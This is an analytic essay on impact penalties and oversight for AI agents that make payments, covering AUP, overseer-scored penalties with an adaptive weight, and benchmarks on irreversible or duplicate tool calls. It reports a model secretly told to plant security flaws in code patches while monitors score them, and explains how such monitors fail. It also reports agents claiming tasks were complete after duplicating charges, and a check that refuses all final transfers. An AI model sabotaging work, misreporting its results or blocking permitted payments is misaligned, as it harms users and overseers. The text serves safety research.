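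The earlier suggestion that such a split would attribute the felling to the recipient's choice therefore holds only if the recipient could have felled the trees without the money. The later method of Triantafyllou and colleagues attributes the rest of the effect to the changed state of the world, which here is the recipient's new ability to hire a saw. If a designer halved the recipient's part, the penalty would be 0.452 for persuading somebody who owns a saw and 0.904 for paying somebody who has to hire one, and it is hard to see why persuasion should get the smaller penalty.

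The 2023 paper tested the measure in a version of the sepsis simulation described earlier. For treatments that failed, the researchers collected alternative actions that would have raised the probability of success by at least 0.8. When the clinician's trust in the AI was set at 0.6, nearly 40 per cent of the AI's alternative actions had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician alone. Other people's responses can therefore account for most of an action's effect. In a second simulation, with six agents moving through a network, a wrong assumption about how chance affects outcomes could make the estimates much less accurate.

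In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) defines an agent as having an impact incentive on a variable if every best policy moves that variable more than a set distance from its value under a baseline policy. The definition doesn't consider whose choice the change was or whether the agent gains from it. An agent rewarded for settled invoices has an impact incentive on the neighbour's trees if every best policy includes settling the invoice for felling them.

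Carey also discusses path-specific objectives, under which the reward ignores the agent's influence through a chosen channel. Under such an objective, an agent whose task was to clear the land would have no reason to pay for the felling. The invoice agent would still pay, because its task doesn't depend on the trees being felled.

### What the designer has to know

Impact penalties appealed to researchers partly because a designer could use them without first working out what everybody wants. Each measure that protects the neighbour gives up some of that advantage. The most general form of the considerate agent does not need to know who else exists or what they can do. It needs only a set of possible value functions and their probabilities, but that set has to include the neighbour's liking for trees. Giving each person a separate coefficient also requires telling people apart. The sum of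 empowerments has to cover what every bystander can do, which Yang and colleagues consider unrealistic when there are many. Heitzig and Potham's approach requires a model of how people act when pursuing any given goal, and somebody has to decide who counts as a person.

One shortcut is for the agent to estimate another's reward as what it would itself receive in that position, as in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019). A payer that values only its balance would conclude that the neighbour, who has as much money as before, has lost nothing. It would also estimate that the recipient gains 0.096 from holding the money for ten steps before spending it.

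Alamdari and colleagues suggest learning what others value through observation, simulation or surveys of large numbers of people. They warn that a designer who gets this wrong may believe a policy protects people when it does not. If the designer thinks there is a one in ten chance that the neighbour cares about the trees, the expected loss drops from 0.904 to 0.090. People's rewards may also be on very different scales, and the coefficients can correct for this only if someone knows the right correction. Heitzig and Potham avoid the scale problem by using the probability of attaining a goal, which always lies between 0 and 1.

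Even if the designer has to learn about people, a separate penalty may make the agent's reward easier to interpret, as Krakovna tentatively suggested on AXRP. A reviewer could look up the weight on the neighbour's trees, which would be difficult with a single learned reward for everything.

The designer needs to know what people can do as much as what they want. Suppose the neighbour could stop the felling by objecting before it starts. If the designer assumes that everyone acts as well as possible, as AUP does for the agent, the neighbour loses nothing when the payment goes through. If there is an even chance that the neighbour will hear about the plan in time, the expected loss is 0.452. If nobody tells the neighbour, it is the full 0.904.

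## Payment checks for language-model agents

The penalties discussed so far need a value for every state the agent might reach. The orchard example has only twelve states, but nobody can list the states of a language-model agent that reads invoices and calls a payment service. Overman and Bayati's method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, keeps the form of the AUP penalty, a sum of absolute differences from a default action, but replaces attainable utilities with scores.

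### Scoring a payment against deferring it

At each step the agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility, a number for how well the action serves its own task. One proposal is always a cautious default, such as "defer". Several overseers then score every proposal. An overseer can be a smaller language model, a hand-written rule or anything else that returns a number. The agent takes the action with the highest adjusted score, and the default wins ties:

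Δ(a) = Σ |q_i(a) − q_i(default)|

adjusted score = U(a) − λ × Δ(a)

Here q_i(a) is the score that overseer i gives action a, and U(a) is the action's utility. Suppose one overseer checks what the recipient is likely to do with the money, a second compares the invoice with the order, and a third checks the budget. The scores are invented, and the results below are new calculations from the published formulas.

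| Overseer | "Defer" | "Pay" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Order | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Budget | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The penalty for paying is 0.8. If paying has a utility of 0.6 and deferring 0.1, then at λ = 0.5 the adjusted score for paying is 0.2 and the agent pays. At λ = 1 the score is −0.2 and the agent defers, as it does for any λ above 0.625.

The first overseer can give a low score to a payment for felling an orchard whether the felling is ten steps away or 500, so the penalty need not shrink with delay as AUP's does. But the overseer has to foresee the felling. If all three overseers give "pay" and "defer" the same score, the penalty is 0 and the agent pays at any λ. Overman and Bayati's proofs exclude this case by assuming that every action except the default has a penalty above zero. Even errors of 0.05 in each score could lower the penalty to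 0.6, and the agent would then pay at any λ below 0.83.

Because the penalty uses absolute differences, it also penalizes actions that overseers prefer to the default. If the invoice is overdue and the "pay" and "defer" columns are swapped, every overseer rates paying at least as highly as deferring, but the penalty is still 0.8 and the agent still defers at λ = 1. A designer could avoid this by making the default whichever action has the highest average score. Overman and Bayati tested this rule and three others for choosing the default, and with all four the rate of harmful choices stayed within 1.1 percentage points of its target.

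### A weight that rises after a loss

Instead of fixing λ in advance, as with AUP, the designer chooses α, the average loss they will tolerate, and the method adjusts λ after every action:

next λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is a number from 0 to 1 that someone measures after the action, and η sets how quickly λ moves. With η = 0.3 and α = 0.05, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.015. If the agent in the example pays at λ = 0.5 and the payment is harmful, λ rises to 0.785. The agent then defers the next eleven payments of this kind, until λ has fallen to 0.62, and then pays again.

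The method is therefore designed to limit how often harm occurs, and it doesn't try to prevent every instance. Overman and Bayati prove that after T steps

average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/T

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight at which the agent always takes the default. The result holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses. In the payment example, an agent that starts at λ = 0 could exceed its target by up to 3.1 percentage points over its first 100 decisions.

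A guarantee on average loss is awkward for payments. If the loss is 1 for any bad payment, overpaying by a cent counts the same as losing the whole budget. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes and should work alongside checks on individual actions.

### Sabotaged code and text adventures

The first experiment used 300 issues from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. For each issue, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a quick patch, a more careful one and a thorough one. Each patch's utility depended on how many turns the model had used. Half the time, the researchers secretly told the model to hide a security flaw in the thorough patch. Ten copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each scored the patches after seeing four random files from the project. The quick patch was the default, and choosing a sabotaged patch counted as a loss of 1.

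The second experiment used two text-adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels unethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each game ten times for 100 steps, while five copies of Haiku 4.5 scored Sonnet's options for concerns such as harm and honesty. The default was the option with the fewest violations, and only violations beyond that minimum counted as a loss.

| Setting | Sabotaged patches chosen | Issues solved | Violations, first game | Reward, first game | Violations, second game | Reward, second game |
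|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% | 0% | 35 | 0% | 250 |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 6.2% | 40 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 10.9% | 49 | 8.2% | 332 |
| Target of 15% | 14.0% | 16.7% | 12.7% | 56 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% | 21.5% | 54 | 30.0% | 435 |

The rates of harm stayed close to their targets, but this is weak evidence that the overseers are good, because the rule for λ pushes the rate towards the target even if their scores are poor. A better test is how much useful work the agent still does. In the SWE-bench experiment, an agent that ignored the overseers and picked at random between the thorough patch and the quick one, choosing the thorough patch often enough to match each rate of sabotage in the table, would have solved about 13.5, 15.0 and 16.3 per cent of the issues. The overseers' scores therefore added less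 than one percentage point. They seem to have helped more in the games. In the first, with a target of 15 per cent, the agent earned as much as the unpenalized one while committing about three fifths as many violations.

The method's main advantage is that λ adapts. After the researchers raised the share of sabotaged patches from 20 to 80 per cent partway through, the method with a 5 per cent target let through 6.1 per cent, while a majority vote among the overseers, with its own adjustable threshold, let through 18.2 per cent. In a gridworld where the risk of harm changed with the seasons, the adjustable λ earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for AUP with a fixed λ, at nearly the same rate of harm. A payments agent could face a similar change when someone starts sending it fraudulent invoices. But in all these tests the loss was known right after each action.

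### When nobody sees the loss in time

When an agent makes the irrevocable orchard payment, the trees are still standing, so there is no damage to observe. Suppose the agent starts at λ = 0.5, a payment like the one in the example comes up at every step, and each payment causes harm ten steps later. If the designer records a loss of 0 each time because the harm hasn't happened yet, λ reaches 0 after 34 payments. The recorded loss rate is 0 even though every payment is harmful.

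Overman and Bayati also analyse a version that updates λ only once each loss is known. In the example, the agent makes eleven harmful payments before the first loss raises λ. As the remaining losses arrive one by one, λ rises to 3.6, and the agent defers the next 211 payments before it starts paying again. The average loss is close to 5 per cent, as the theorem requires, but the eleven payments and the orchards are not recovered.

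The theorem for this version assumes that every loss becomes known within D steps, and it adds D/T to the bound. If an agent makes ten payments a day and their effects can take 90 days to appear, D is 900, and the extra term stays above one percentage point for 90,000 payments, or nearly 25 years. Recipients have no general deadline for spending money, so there may be no valid D.

The designer could instead have another model judge each payment immediately and use its verdict as the loss. Random errors in the verdicts average out over time, but Overman and Bayati show that consistent errors may not. A judge that has a record of the transfer but can't predict the felling would record a loss of 0 every time. The designer can't rely on the payment service's confirmation either. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for clearing agents' transactions, points out that an agent can make a valid payment to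 an honest merchant and still harm its user by ordering the wrong thing.

Another assumption is that the default never causes a loss, which is often false for payments. *FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) simulates a merchant whose payment processor, ledger, order system and bank statement temporarily give conflicting records of whether a customer's money has arrived. The merchant must choose whether to ship the goods, refund the customer, charge again or wait, and the order lapses after eight minutes. A hand-written strategy that took no irreversible step until an authoritative check returned a final outcome was right in 85.4 per cent of cases. On average it left the merchant $31.37 worse off than a reference strategy given the timing and outcome of the charge in advance. Nearly all of that loss came from cases where the outcome arrived after the deadline, which cost the merchant $245.16 each.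 Language models tested on a smaller set were right as often as this strategy but lost about twice as much money. A penalty that treats waiting as harmless would not count the money lost to missed deadlines.

### Which payments are final

How final a payment is depends on the method. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026), agents buy data with digital dollars on a public blockchain and cannot recover a settled payment by correcting their work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which grades twelve classes of agent action, also lists wire transfers and settlement as irreversible. Card payments are easier to reverse. A merchant can cancel an authorization before collecting the money, and a cardholder can dispute a settled charge and, if the dispute succeeds, get the money back as a chargeback. Because the cardholder cannot order a chargeback alone, a settled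 card payment is still irrevocable by the strict definition. Of these methods, the escrow described earlier comes closest to a refundable payment. Refunds can be final too, and Sharma treats the merchant's refunds as irreversible.

### Knowing which calls cannot be undone

An agent pays by making a tool call, a request to outside software. Many agents make these requests through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets a tool's provider label it as, for example, read-only or destructive. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) examined 98,291 tools from the protocol's official registry. Only 12.9 per cent both could make changes and had a label saying whether those changes were destructive. Only 3.1 per cent had a label declaring a destructive operation, so most tools give an overseer no usable warning.

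Waghmare and Sufi assigned their own classes to 536 tools and put 115 of them in the most irreversible class. They could compare 481 tools with the providers' labels, which implied a different class for 118. For 20 of those 118, an agent following the labels would not have asked for approval when the researchers' classes required it. The researchers' own classes are also uncertain. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 tools with AI help, the new rating matched the original for only 75 and was stricter for 67.

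They also replayed recorded agent runs to see when a guard based on their classes would have asked for approval. It would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular call, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that asks before any change. But it would also have asked 1,904 times during 1,209 ordinary runs, and somebody who has to approve that many requests may stop reading them.

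Small models often ignore irreversibility even when warned about it. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, class an action as destructive if it deletes data, reaches other people or moves money. They instructed a four-billion-parameter model to ask before any irreversible action, but in one test it still made 94 deletions and sent emails without confirmation. Training raised its success rate on familiar tasks from 53 to 99 per cent. But its habit of asking depended partly on the names of the tools used in training, and the model lost much of that habit in an online shop with unfamiliar tools. Adding labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little.

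The strongest models do much better when their tools show a reason for doubt. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to take irreversible actions, such as cancelling the reservation of a person whose name matched two records. When the search showed one record but reported that there were two, 36 earlier agents went ahead in 54 per cent of runs, while Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra never did. When the search gave no sign of the second record, these three acted in 93 to 100 per cent of runs. A payments agent that looks up a supplier by name would have the same problem if its directory returned only the first match.

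A reversible action may never be undone. When Zhao and colleagues made the action reversible in a test with 13 earlier agents, agents that had held back became more willing to act. However, of the 12 that acted despite a sign of a second record, 11 told the user about it in at most half of those runs. Similarly, a refundable payment may never be recalled, because the user cannot ask for a reversal without knowing there is something to reverse.

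One response is to block any call with no known way to undo it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) searches for a sequence of later calls that would undo a proposed one, scores the sequence by its weakest step and refuses the call if the score is below 0.8. Irreversible steps score 0. In simulated customer-service tasks, the check improved the average task reward in eight of 18 combinations of model and domain, and it often made stronger models perform worse. Applied to payments, it would refuse every final transfer, including rent payments, because it doesn't weigh an action's benefit against its irreversibility.

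### Paying twice

An agent can also do damage by repeating a legitimate payment. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models in simulated services, including billing, where requests sometimes timed out. A timeout does not show whether the request went through, so an agent that retries may charge a customer twice.

When the service had carried out a request but its confirmation was lost, the six strongest models checked before trying again and duplicated the action in 0.5 per cent of cases. When the original request was still in transit, the check found nothing, and they duplicated the action in 56 per cent of cases. When the network delivered one request twice, the duplication rate was 74 per cent. Li proves that checking alone cannot prevent duplicates unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in transit. The problem resembles the delayed felling,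 since in both cases the agent looks for an effect before it has happened.

An idempotency key prevents most duplicate actions. It is a label that the agent attaches to a request so that the service carries it out only once, however often it arrives. When every service accepted keys, duplicates fell from 28 to 4 per cent across four models. The billing service accepted keys for charges from the start, and the strongest models duplicated only 1.5 per cent of the writes that could carry a key. The high duplication rates therefore apply mainly to services without keys. Software that retried failed requests automatically, without involving the model, reduced the share of runs with no duplicates or missing actions from 72 to 50 per cent.

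Sellers can also ask agents to pay twice for the same data. Chen and colleagues, whose company BlockRun runs the gateway the agents used, gave 12 models 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. The payments settled on a real blockchain, though the budgets were a few cents and the sellers shared one wallet. When a seller asked for another payment for data the agent had already bought, the agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests it received, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each completed 79 of the 80 tasks without a payment or budget error. Each task was run only once, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on repeat payments is hard to attribute to chance.

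AUP would hardly register a duplicate payment. By the time the payer with 1,000 sums pays the same recipient again, the orchard is already lost, so only "purse" changes and the average penalty is 0.0003. An overseer with access to the receipts could do better by giving the second payment a low score, but the weight on that score depends on someone noticing past mistakes. In Li's experiments, the agents reported the task as completed in 90 per cent of the runs in which they had duplicated an action. If the designer calculated the loss from those reports, λ would usually fall after a double payment.
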